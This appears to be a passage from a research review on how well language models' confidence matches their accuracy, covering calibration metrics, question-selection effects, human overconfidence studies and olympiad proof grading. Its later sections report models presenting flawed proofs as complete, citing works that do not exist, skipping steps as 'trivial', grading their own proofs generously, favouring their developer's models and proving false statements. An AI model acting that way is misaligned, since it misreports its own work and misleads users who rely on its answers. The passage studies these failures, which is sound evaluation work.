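The calibration errors hint at such a rise. Random confidence scores average 50%, which is closer to o3's accuracy than o3's mean confidence of 55%, yet o3 had a slightly lower calibration error. That can happen if o3's confidence was less spread out than the random scores, or if it was somewhat higher on right answers. An AUROC would have helped decide between these explanations, but the study does not report one. With about 500 right answers, the AUROC's 95% interval would have been only about 3 points either way.

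### Underconfidence on easy questions

If o3 simply stated lower confidence on every question, it should be underconfident on easy ones. Han and colleagues tested this on the training portion of GSM8K, which gave them more data, and saw similar trends on GSM1k, a comparable dataset.

On these problems, o3 got 96.7% right but stated a mean confidence of 84%. The other three models had similar accuracy, stated 99% or 100% confidence, and had calibration errors of 3% or 4%. The calibration error for o3 was 24%, almost twice the 13-point gap between its accuracy and mean confidence, because its low confidence was concentrated in some of the answers. It sometimes stated less than 50% for problems it almost always solved. Han and colleagues read a selection of its outputs and found no obvious pattern in when it did this.

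Adding a few words to the prompt to ask o3 to explain its confidence eliminated its confidence scores between 0% and 50% and reduced its calibration error from 24% to 9%. The change did not make the model any better at mathematics.

The study gives no results for the changed prompt on Humanity's Last Exam. If the prompt had the same effect there, and o3's confidence were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, its mean confidence would rise to 75% and the confidence gap would grow from 35 to 55 points. The prompt that made o3 look better calibrated on easy problems could therefore make it look much worse calibrated on hard ones. o3's low calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam may depend partly on the wording of one prompt.

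Still, o3's mean stated confidence fell by 29 points from the easy questions of GSM8K to the very hard ones of Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 22 for o4-mini, 7 for o1 and 4 for o3-mini. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are "not completely uncalibrated". But o3's accuracy fell by 76 points between the two sets, so its confidence fell by much less than it should have. Among the very hard questions, its confidence gave little indication of whether an answer was correct.

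### A discrepancy in the published errors

The RMS error can't be smaller than the confidence gap, but all four errors in the study's results for Humanity's Last Exam are smaller. For o1, the gap is 85 points and the published error is 83. Rounding could explain the difference for o3, where the gap is 34.7 points and the error is 34, but it can't explain the differences of about 2 to 3 points for the other models.

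The errors with random confidence are also too low. If confidence is spread evenly from 0% to 100% and unrelated to correctness, the expected RMS error depends only on accuracy:

random-confidence error = √( ((1 − a)³ + a³) / 3 )

This gives about 51% for o1, 47% for o3-mini, 43% for o4-mini and 41% for o3. The published figures are 4 to 6 points lower. This comparison is useful because it does not depend on how the models distributed their confidence.

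Scale Labs states on its leaderboard that it used the implementation from Hendrycks and colleagues with the default settings. *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, from the open-source library pytorch-ood, contains a version of calibration code that it credits to another of Hendrycks's projects. This version sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into bins of 100, adding any left over to the last bin. It adds up the errors for every bin except the last, but still divides by the total number of answers. The omitted bin contains the most confident answers, which usually have the largest errors when a model is overconfident.

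Such a mistake would produce figures close to the published ones. With 2,500 answers, the code would omit one of 25 bins. If o1 had stated 93% confidence for every answer and been right equally often in every bin, its calibration error would fall from 85% to 85 × √(24/25), or 83.3%. The published figure is 83%. For o3-mini, which was tested only on the roughly 2,150 text-only questions, the last bin would hold about 150 answers. The same calculation gives 79.7%, and the published figure is 80%.

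If confidence were random, omitting the last 100 of 2,500 answers would lower o3's expected error from 41% to about 39%, still above the published 36%. But if a few of the 2,500 answers were missing, the last bin would hold almost 200 answers, and omitting it would give about 36% for o3 and 45% for o1, which match the published figures.

These matches make an omitted bin a plausible explanation but do not prove it. The pytorch-ood code is a third party's version, so it does not show what Scale AI ran. Similar discrepancies could arise if Han and colleagues calculated mean confidence and calibration error from slightly different sets of answers. One figure in their GSM8K results also looks like a misprint. For o1 with the changed prompt, they list 93.3% accuracy, 100% confidence and a 4% error, although the gap between accuracy and confidence is already 6.7 points. They write that the prompt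 did not affect accuracy, which was 96.4% before the change.

Whatever the cause, the discrepancy is too small to affect the study's main finding. An error of 85% instead of 83% would make o1 look slightly more overconfident. But anyone who used the pytorch-ood code on a small set of very hard problems could get seriously misleading results. With 200 answers, the code would omit half of them, so a model that stated 90% confidence and got every answer wrong would have a calculated error of 64% instead of 90%. With 100 to 199 answers, the code would skip the only bin, and the calculated error would always be zero.

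### What to report when accuracy is low

Researchers should report mean confidence and accuracy separately. A calibration error of 40% could come from a model that averages 43% confidence and gets 3% of answers right, or from one that averages 90% confidence and gets 50% right. With both numbers, readers can see how much of an improvement in calibration error came from better answers and how much from lower confidence. They can also check that the calibration error is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

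A constant forecast, which gives every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy a, is a better baseline than random confidence because it shows whether varying the confidence from answer to answer improved the score. Its Brier score is a × (1 − a), which readers can calculate from the accuracy alone. This baseline has an advantage over the model because it uses an accuracy known only after the test. To make the comparison fairer, a researcher could estimate the accuracy on half of the questions and apply the constant forecast to the other half.

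*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much fuller reporting can reveal, although accuracy in its test was not low. It analyses 554 placement decisions that GPT-4.1 made in a collaborative task with images, of which 296, or 53%, were correct. It gives three sets of confidence scores for the same decisions:

| Confidence score | Mean (%) | Gap (points) | ECE (%) | Brier score | AUROC |
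|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output probability | 97.3 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 0.439 | 0.644 |
| Output probability after rescaling | 53.1 | −0.3 | 15.7 | 0.271 | 0.623 |
| Probability the model gave when asked | 54.7 | 1.3 | 15.2 | 0.253 | 0.648 |

Rescaling the output probabilities reduced the ECE by almost two-thirds but did not improve discrimination. A reader who saw only the calibration errors might think the rescaled scores were much better at identifying mistakes. At 53% accuracy, a constant forecast of 53% would have a Brier score of 0.249, slightly better than any of the three, even though all three ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance.

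Any report of AUROC should include a confidence interval and the number of right answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* gives an interval of 0.59 to 0.68 for its first score, with 296 right answers and 258 wrong ones. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* gives no AUROC when a model has fewer than five right or five wrong answers. That minimum is sensible but low, because with five right answers among thousands of wrong ones, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.5 would run from about 0.25 to 0.75.

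## How choosing hard questions produces apparent overconfidence

Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models had got wrong. This kind of selection can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident, because it discards the right answers that justified the model's confidence.

### A calibrated model on the questions it missed

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It states 90% confidence on 700 and gets 70 of those wrong. It states 50% confidence on the other 300 and gets 150 wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its mean confidence and accuracy are both 78%.

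A researcher then makes a hard test out of the 220 questions it missed. If the model gives the same answers again, its accuracy is 0%, and its mean confidence is:

(70 × 90% + 150 × 50%) / 220 ≈ 63%

The confidence gap has grown from zero to 63 points, although no answer or confidence number has changed. Selecting only the 780 questions the model got right makes it look underconfident, because its accuracy on them is 100% and its mean confidence is about 82%. Together, the two tests show a hard–easy effect, which is overconfidence on hard question sets and less overconfidence, or underconfidence, on easy ones.

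The size of the selection effect depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that stated 78% on all 1,000 questions and got 78% right would also be calibrated, but its confidence would exceed its accuracy by 78 points on the questions it missed. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, suggests that real models may be closer to this case than to the first. The models in the experiment could identify the very hardest tasks as hard, but below that level their difficulty ratings barely tracked their own success.

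The effect also has an upper limit. A calibrated model misses a smaller share of the questions on which it is more confident, so its mean confidence on the questions it missed can't exceed its accuracy on the full set. Readers can use this limit to check whether selection alone could explain a published result.

### When the tested model did not filter the questions

The effect is weaker if one model filters the questions and another takes the test. Suppose the model above is the filter, and a newer model states the same confidence on each question and is also calibrated over all 1,000. Suppose also that, among questions with the same confidence, the two models' mistakes are unrelated. The newer model then gets 90% of the 70 high-confidence questions right and half of the other 150. Its accuracy on the hard test is 63%, the same as its mean confidence, so it does not appear overconfident.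 The test is harder for it than the full set, where it got 78% right, but its mean confidence is lower by the same amount.

However, models often make the same mistakes. They may have learned the same misconception from similar training data, or the same trick in the question may have misled them. Wrong answer keys also cause models to be marked wrong on the same questions. The table shows what happens if the newer model automatically repeats some share of the filter's misses and is as accurate on the rest as it usually is at that confidence.

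| Share of the filter's misses repeated | Accuracy on the hard test (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| A quarter | 47 | 63 | 16 |
| Half | 31 | 63 | 31 |
| All | 0 | 63 | 63 |

The newer model is calibrated over the full set in every row. If it repeats half of the filter's misses, it makes correspondingly fewer mistakes on the questions the filter got right, but the hard test leaves those questions out. Selection can therefore make even a model released after the filtering look overconfident, and the size of the effect depends on how many mistakes the model shares with the filter.

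### The dispute in psychology

Psychologists had a similar argument about people. In a typical experiment, people chose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and stated their confidence, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. They were usually overconfident, and more so on harder questions. Many researchers attributed this to biased thinking, such as looking only for evidence that supports the answer they chose.

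Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed apparent overconfidence to the choice of questions. They argued that people base their confidence on cues that work well in everyday life. For example, in pairs of German cities where only one had a team in the top football league, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. People who rely on this cue should be about 91% confident, and they would be right about that often across all such pairs. But quiz writers like questions on which the usual cues fail, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong.

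To test this, they randomly sampled 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They asked 80 students which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

| Question set | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | 52.9 | 66.7 | 13.8 |
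| Random pairs of cities | 71.7 | 70.8 | −0.9 |

Warning students about overconfidence did not reduce it, and neither did offering a prize for the best performance. In a second experiment with 97 other students, the gap was again much larger on the general-knowledge questions (about 14 to 16 points) than on the questions about cities (about 2 to 4 points).

Gigerenzer and colleagues also picked 50 of the city questions that matched the general-knowledge questions in difficulty. The students were just as overconfident on these as on the general-knowledge questions. This shows that selection can produce the effect, but not that it caused the original overconfidence. The researchers judged difficulty from the students' own answers, so the matched set overrepresented questions that these students had missed, much like the 220 questions in the example above.

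The students were better at estimating their total scores. After the 50 general-knowledge questions, they underestimated their score by only about one on average. On the city questions, they underestimated it by about nine out of 50. They seem to have expected a quiz to be tricky, but did not apply this expectation to their confidence in each answer. Researchers could ask models to estimate their total score on a hard test, to see whether a model can recognise that the test is hard even when its confidence in each answer is too high.

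### Random error and the hard–easy effect

Random error in confidence can also look like bias. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) reanalysed three studies and found that the same data could show overconfidence or underconfidence depending on the method of analysis. It reproduced both results with a model that adds random error to people's true judgments.

For example, suppose someone gets all of 100 easy questions right and 60 of 100 hard ones. They state 100% confidence on half of each set. On the other half, they state 80% for the easy questions and 20% for the hard ones. Their confidence on the hard questions is unrelated to whether they are right. Only 80 of the 100 answers they give with 100% confidence are right, so they look overconfident. But on the easy questions alone they look underconfident, because their mean confidence is 90% and their accuracy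 is 100%.

Critics of Gigerenzer and colleagues pointed out that the random pairs of cities were also easier than the general-knowledge questions. Griffin and Tversky argued in 1992 that this difference in difficulty could explain the whole result, and found overconfidence on questions about American states where accuracy was 49% to 68%. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, also argued that overconfidence is not explained by how questions are selected and persists when they are sampled randomly.

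*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) compared 95 sets of results from selected questions with 35 from random samples. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups. It exceeded accuracy by 9 points on the selected questions, where accuracy was 64%, and by 1 point on the random samples, where accuracy was 72%. Among hard sets with the same accuracy, about 65%, the gap was 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random samples. Selection therefore contributed to overconfidence even at equal difficulty, but some overconfidence remained without it.

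Juslin and colleagues argued that much of the hard–easy effect came from how researchers measured it. One cause is that the confidence scale has limits, so someone whose true confidence is 100% can only err downwards, and someone whose true confidence is 50% on a two-choice question can only err upwards. Another cause is that researchers used accuracy to measure both difficulty and overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy. If someone gets a few extra questions right by luck, the set looks easier and they also look underconfident.

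To remove the effect of luck, they used a method from *Overconfidence* (1999), measuring difficulty on half of the questions and the confidence gap on the other half. They applied it to 17 random samples from their own laboratory and used a model of random error to correct for the ends of the scale. Before the corrections, the gap grew by 6.3 points for each 10-point fall in accuracy. After both, it grew by 2.0 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They warned that errors in the two corrections could add up.

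In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle proved that someone who is perfectly calibrated on every question will almost always show a hard–easy effect across tests. Suppose a person has a 75% chance of getting each question right, always states 75%, and takes several tests of 50 questions. Luck will typically move the score by about 6 percentage points, so the person will look overconfident on tests where they score below 75% and underconfident on tests where they score above it. He showed that the effect appears whenever confidence varies less than accuracy from test to test, and concluded that finding it doesn't help researchers choose between explanations of overconfidence.

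This effect of luck is too small to matter on Humanity's Last Exam. With 2,500 questions and a true accuracy of 8%, luck would typically move a model's score by only about half a percentage point. Filtering out the questions that models got right has a much larger effect than a few unlucky answers.

The dispute did not show that human overconfidence is always an artefact. Juslin and colleagues reviewed only studies of two-choice general-knowledge questions, and they noted that people are more overconfident when they must give a range that probably contains an unknown number. Moore and Healy distinguished three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's performance, overestimating one's rank among others, and being too certain of an answer. They concluded that excessive certainty was the most persistent.

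### Difficulty without selection: LifeEval

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested the hard–easy effect in 11 models. They preregistered the study, which means that they committed to their main analyses in advance. Five of the question sets were existing ones:

- BoolQ, with true-or-false trivia questions
- SciQ, with multiple-choice science questions
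- LSAT-AR, with logic problems from the American law school admission test
- SAT-EN, with reading questions from an American college admission test
- HaluEval, in which models judged ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false

Across all the question sets, the models' mean stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on the logic problems, where accuracy was 58.6%, and on HaluEval. All but the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident on SciQ and SAT-EN, where the models did well. The average gap of 9 points therefore depends on the mix of questions and on which responses the researchers could use. They analysed only the questions that every model answered in a usable form, which reduced the logic set from 230 questions to 86, and they left out 54 responses in which a model answered with something like "maybe".

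These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues created a sixth set, LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age that person has reached, and the model guesses the age at which they will die. The model also states the probability that its guess will be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age. The researchers calculated the actual probability from US Social Security Administration life tables.

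This avoids two of the problems in the psychological studies. The researchers set the difficulty before any model answered, so they did not select questions that models had missed. They also compared confidence with a calculated probability instead of a count of right answers, so lucky guesses could not affect the result. A hard–easy effect still appeared:

| Required precision | Mean stated confidence (%) | Actual probability (%) | Gap (points) |
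|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2 | 9.6 | 24.6 |
| Within 20 years | 80.5 | 92.0 | −11.5 |

Overconfidence rose as the required precision became stricter, but models differed widely around the averages. The slope in the next table measures how much of an increase in difficulty turns into overconfidence. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as much as it should, and a slope of 1 means it hardly changes.

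| Model | Type | Mean stated confidence (%) | Actual probability (%) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2 | 54.4 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4 | 53.8 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1 | 54.5 | 0.18 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.1 | 54.2 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8 | 54.0 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6 | 53.8 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8 | 54.5 | 0.60 |
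| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7 | 53.3 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0 | 53.5 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9 | 48.4 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8 | 53.0 | 1.00 |

All the models made similarly good guesses, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which did a little worse. The best possible guesses would have had an average probability of 56.8% of being right. The models differed much more in their confidence. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability of being right averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The chat models included older and smaller ones, so reasoning training may not account for all of this difference.

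LifeEval shows that some models have a hard–easy effect even when nobody selects questions because models get them wrong. It does not rule out random error as the cause, because when the actual probability is near 10%, an estimate has more room to be too high than too low. It is also an unusually easy test of whether a model notices difficulty, since the question states how precise the guess must be. A model can estimate its chances from life tables, which may have been in its training data, but on an expert chemistry question it has to recognise that its own knowledge or reasoning is inadequate. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro was so well calibrated on LifeEval but had a calibration error of 72% on Humanity's Last Exam.

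### How much selection could explain on Humanity's Last Exam

o1 helped to filter the questions, and its mean confidence on the exam was 93%. The ceiling described earlier gives a rough test of whether selection alone could have produced this number. About 13,000 of the more than 70,000 logged attempts passed the filter. Suppose each attempt was a separate question, o1 would have got every rejected question right, and it would have got 8% of the accepted ones right, as it did on the final exam. Its accuracy over all the submissions would then have been about 83%.

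If o1 was calibrated on the submissions, its mean confidence over them would also have been 83%, and it should have been no higher on the harder questions that passed the filter. Even under these generous assumptions, selection leaves about 10 points of o1's stated confidence unexplained. If o1 had answered 70% of the rejected questions correctly, its accuracy over all the submissions would have been about 58%, leaving 35 points unexplained.

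Random error can't explain o1's result either, because even purely random confidence scores would average only 50%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came out after the filtering, so selection could affect its result only through mistakes it shared with the filter models, which included its predecessor Gemini 1.5 Pro. It got 21.6% of the exam right. If it would have got every rejected question right, a version that always stated the same confidence and was calibrated across the exam and rejected questions together would state about 85%, and its calibration error on the exam would be about 64%. If it would have got 80% of the rejected questions right, the stated confidence would be about 69% and the error about 48%. The published error was 72%, so selection could in principle explain a large part of it, but probably not all.

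Even this explanation would not mean that the model's confidence was reliable. In both scenarios, the model gives every question the same confidence, so its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Selection also poorly explains the 22-point difference in calibration error between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Both came out after the filtering and were about equally accurate, so selection should have affected them about equally unless Gemini shared many more mistakes with the filter models than GPT-5 did.

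How much selection matters to users depends on where their questions come from. A scientist who asks a model about every problem that comes up in a week is closer to the students comparing random pairs of cities, so the gap on Humanity's Last Exam would probably exaggerate the model's overconfidence on those problems. Someone who uses a model only after other models have failed selects questions much as the exam's organisers did. For that person, the large gap is a realistic warning, even if selection produced most of it.

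### A test that would separate the two

The most direct test would measure a model's confidence on a random sample of expert questions that no model has filtered. Researchers would ask specialists to write questions from their own work, check the answers, and keep every sound question regardless of how models did on it. They would record the tested model's confidence and accuracy on the whole sample, then apply a filter like the one for Humanity's Last Exam and measure both again on the questions that passed. The gap between confidence and accuracy on the full sample would be overconfidence that the filter did not cause, and any increase after filtering would be the selection effect.

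If the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam still have the rejected submissions, they could run a version of this test without commissioning new questions. They would need to check the answer keys for a random sample, because the rejected questions never reached human review. The exam's existing private set would not be enough, since it contains only questions that passed the filter. People also wrote the rejected questions to defeat models, so the sample could isolate the effect of the filter but not the effect of the writers' choices.

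Researchers could also select hard subjects instead of hard questions, using the split-half method from the psychological studies. They would use half of the questions in each subject to find the subjects where a model does worst, then measure its confidence gap on the other half. Because they would not choose the questions in the second half based on the model's mistakes on them, overconfidence in the hardest subjects would be much harder to attribute to selection.

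## Competition mathematics: flawed proofs presented as complete

In a mathematical olympiad, contestants write full proofs and expert judges mark every step. Models that attempt olympiad problems seldom say how confident they are, but they nearly always present their proofs as finished. In early 2025 most of those proofs were wrong. By spring 2026 the best models' proofs were nearly all correct, but most models would still write a proof of a false statement when asked.

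### Why new competition problems are a clean test

Organisers write new problems for each olympiad and keep them secret until the day of the contest, so a model trained earlier cannot have seen them. For *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) therefore tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025. They concluded that contamination had affected results on older problem sets.

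Olympiad problems also largely avoid the selection effect that complicates Humanity's Last Exam, because organisers choose them for being hard for strong students, not because particular models failed them. MathArena's Apex set shows the problem with selecting by model failure. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper on MathArena, the Apex team looked for 2025 competition problems that four leading models failed on every attempt. At a late stage the team had 24 problems, but it removed 12 after closer checking found flaws that made them unsolvable.

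Marking the whole proof matters as much as using new problems. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for all positive integers k such that

(1 / (n + 1)) × Σ C(n, i)^k, summed over i from 0 to n,

is an integer for every positive integer n. Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the expression is (1 + 2^k + 1) / 3, which is an integer only when k is even. One line of arithmetic therefore rules out every odd k and suggests the correct answer, which is all even k. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n. A test that checked only the final answer would give a lucky guess full marks. When experts marked the proofs, none of 11 models averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

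### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

*Proof or Bluff?* evaluated those 11 models, and its first results came from grading done within hours of the problems' release. Each model attempted each of the six problems four times. The models were prompted to give every step of the proof, with a warning that skipping important steps would reduce the grade. Four judges with olympiad experience graded the proofs, two to each problem. The maximum score was 42 points.

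| Model | Mean score out of 42 | Share of points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 25 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 22 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 19 |
| DeepSeek R1 (original) | 2.0 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 4 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 3 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 2 |

According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%. The top four models came out after the contest, so the problems may not have been new to them. The judges also marked those four after the first round, when the solutions were no longer fully anonymous.

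The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know whether they have. The notable exceptions were two of o3's four attempts at problem 2, in which it stated that it could not produce a rigorous solution. Of the 168 attempts by the seven lowest-scoring models, only one, a Grok 3 proof of problem 1, earned full marks, so nearly all of these models' claims of success were false.

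A few attempts are hard to classify. On problem 6, which asks for a proof, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tried several strategies, wrote that "further investigation is needed", and then ended with "The final answer is Yes".

For each flawed solution, the judges recorded the first error and put it in one of four categories:

- logic, such as an unjustified leap from one step to the next
- assumption, where the proof relied on something unproved or false
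- creativity, where the whole strategy was wrong
- algebra or arithmetic

Logical errors were the most common type of error. Models also tended to repeat the same wrong strategy in every attempt. On problem 3, a game between Alice and Bob, most models produced arguments that Bob should win, although Alice has a winning strategy. Calculation was generally reliable, but the original DeepSeek R1 made more calculation errors than the others. On problem 5 it computed one sum as 1,894,391 instead of 3,395,016, and so wrongly concluded that k = 4 did not work.

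Some faults made gaps in the proofs look smaller than they were. o3-mini frequently skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial". In all four of its attempts at problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the judges could not find. It did this most on problems it struggled to solve.

Models' research-level proofs have similar faults. The common failures listed in *QED* (2026) include fabricating citations and skipping the hardest part of a proof while continuing to work on easy steps. Referees in *First Proof Second Batch* rejected one clearly written solution because it justified its most crucial step only by a vague appeal to standard arguments.

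### A flawed proof of problem 2

Problem 2 concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

One of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's attempts goes as follows:

1. Suppose that all the roots of P are real.
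2. Let the roots be 1, 2, …, n.
3. Then (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − k) divides P. Since its roots are all positive, none of its coefficients is zero.
4. This contradicts what the problem says about P, so P must have a nonreal root.

The proof fails at step 2. The problem supplies P, so the solver cannot choose its roots. Step 3 is correct for roots that are all positive, but a mix of positive and negative roots can make a coefficient zero, as in (x − 1)(x + 1) = x² − 1, which has no x term. A valid proof must show that, whatever the real roots are, some k of them give a divisor with no zero coefficients.

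Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted this harder task and made a less obvious mistake. It fixed k − 1 of the roots and tried to show that at least one of the remaining roots would complete a suitable divisor. It correctly argued that if two candidates both made the same coefficient zero, a certain sum of products of the fixed roots must be zero. It then wrote "Continuing this logic" and concluded that all such sums would be zero, which is impossible. *Proof or Bluff?* classes this as a logical error because the model showed the result for one coefficient and asserted it for the rest without proof.

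The conclusion Claude drew, that one of the remaining roots will always work, is also false. Suppose P has roots 1, 2, −3 and −2/3, and k = 3. If the fixed roots are 1 and 2, the two possible divisors are:

(x − 1)(x − 2)(x + 3) = x³ − 7x + 6

(x − 1)(x − 2)(x + 2/3) = x³ − (7/3)x² + 4/3

The first has no x² term and the second has no x term, so neither remaining root works. The theorem still holds for this P, because the roots 1, −3 and −2/3 give a divisor whose coefficients are all nonzero, but Claude's argument does not prove it.

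Both proofs contain mostly correct algebra and end with a firm conclusion. A reader who checked only the calculations would find nothing wrong with either.

### Fewer errors or fewer false claims

Two things determine how often a model presents a flawed proof as complete:

false claims per attempt = share of attempts that fail × share of failures presented as complete

A model that becomes better at mathematics produces a smaller share of flawed proofs. Only a fall in the share of those flawed proofs that it presents as complete would show that it has become better at recognising or admitting its failures. At the 2025 USAMO, nearly all of the weaker models' proofs were flawed, and the models presented nearly all of these flawed proofs as complete.

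The first factor has since fallen sharply. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 USAMO and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, losing only three of the 168 points available over four attempts at each problem. GPT-5.5 came out the month after the contest, so its result is weaker evidence about new problems. In a separate check, official graders gave a DeepSeek system 86% on the 2025 Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. That score would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

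These models must now make fewer false claims per attempt, because they have few failures. Their scores don't measure how they present the remaining failures. Claude Opus 4.6 would be more informative, since it lost 53% of the points on the 2026 USAMO, but *Beyond Benchmarks* does not report how often it admitted that a proof was incomplete.

Scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) have the same limitation. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) credits systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI with solving five of the six problems in 2025. The score on the remaining problem cannot show whether a system was overconfident, because admitting defeat and submitting a worthless proof both earn zero. A perfect score would be even less informative about overconfidence, because it would include no failures.

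Le Duc and Liberti claim the same count for their own method. One copy of GPT-5 writes a proof, and another either accepts it or points out an error. They repeat this up to a fixed limit, so the method can end without a proof, which is a form of abstention. If the second copy accepts a proof, the first translates it into Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A person confirms that the formal theorem matches the original one.

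This final check should catch false claims, but it was incomplete when the paper appeared. A notice dated 7 November 2025 warns readers not to take any of the proofs as correct yet, although the abstract still claims five solved problems. Current models also cannot formally check much of the harder mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* asked models for Lean proofs of 41 statements from recent research papers, and the best score was 17%.

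### How models grade their own proofs

A model that cannot find the errors in its own proof when grading it is unlikely to express appropriate doubt when submitting it. *Proof or Bluff?* tested three models as graders, giving them the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* repeated the test with three newer models, which could also run code to check calculations. The table gives the marks each model awarded its own proofs. The last column is the overestimate divided by the points human judges deducted.

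| Contest | Model | Human grade (%) | Own grade (%) | Overestimate (points) | Share of deductions missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | o3-mini | 2 | 46 | 44 | 45 |
| USAMO 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 44 | 40 | 42 |
| USAMO 2025 | o4-mini | 19 | 38 | 19 | 23 |
| USAMO 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 59 | 12 | 22 |
| USAMO 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 | 86 | 11 | 44 |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95 | 96 | 1 | 13 |

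The overestimates are much smaller in 2026, partly because the newer models' proofs had fewer errors to miss. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed about the same share of the deductions as o3-mini had a year earlier, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about half as large a share as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5.4's result depends on a single point, since the human judges deducted only eight points and the model deducted seven. However, GPT-5.4 also gave the other two models' proofs the same scores as the human judges did, so its accuracy as a grader is not due only to having made few mistakes in its own proofs.

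The two years are not fully comparable. In 2026 the human reviewers could read the model graders' explanations. For two geometry problems with pages of algebra, they assumed the model graders had collectively found every relevant error. If all the model graders missed an error, the human grade would be too high as well.

In 2025, o3-mini's grades also did little to separate better proofs from worse ones. It gave 18.4 points to the solutions that human judges scored highest, at 12.6, and 19.5 to its own, which the judges scored at 0.9. It gave its highest score, 23.8, to QwQ's solutions, which the judges scored at 1.2. o4-mini separated better proofs from worse ones more clearly, but it seemed to favour models from OpenAI, its developer. It overestimated the scores of the four OpenAI models by an average of 8.5 points and those of the other seven models by 2.8.

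### Proofs of false statements

Researchers can measure false claims more directly by asking models to prove false statements, because any claimed proof must be wrong and nobody has to check its steps. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) built such a test from 2025 competition problems. GPT-5 mini used each problem and its solution to write a false but plausible version. A former IMO medallist then improved the wording and discarded versions that were meaningless or obviously false, leaving 504.

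Many of the altered problems ask for a proof of a wrong final answer or for a counterexample that does not exist, or they reverse a property, for example by asking for a winning strategy from a losing position. The altered version of USAMO problem 2 asks for a proof that P has no nonreal root.

GPT-5 mini also judged the responses by majority vote over three runs. It agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250. A model failed only if it missed the flaw and wrote a proof of the false statement. The table gives failure rates for eight of the ten models tested. The last two columns cover only proof problems, split by whether the model could solve the original, true version.

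| Model | All problems (%) | Solved the original (%) | Did not solve the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0 | 21.5 | 47.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5 | 33.3 | 56.4 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 40.0 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
| Grok 4 | 43.4 | 41.0 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 46.6 | 37.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1 | 55.6 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.2 | 57.3 | 70.9 |

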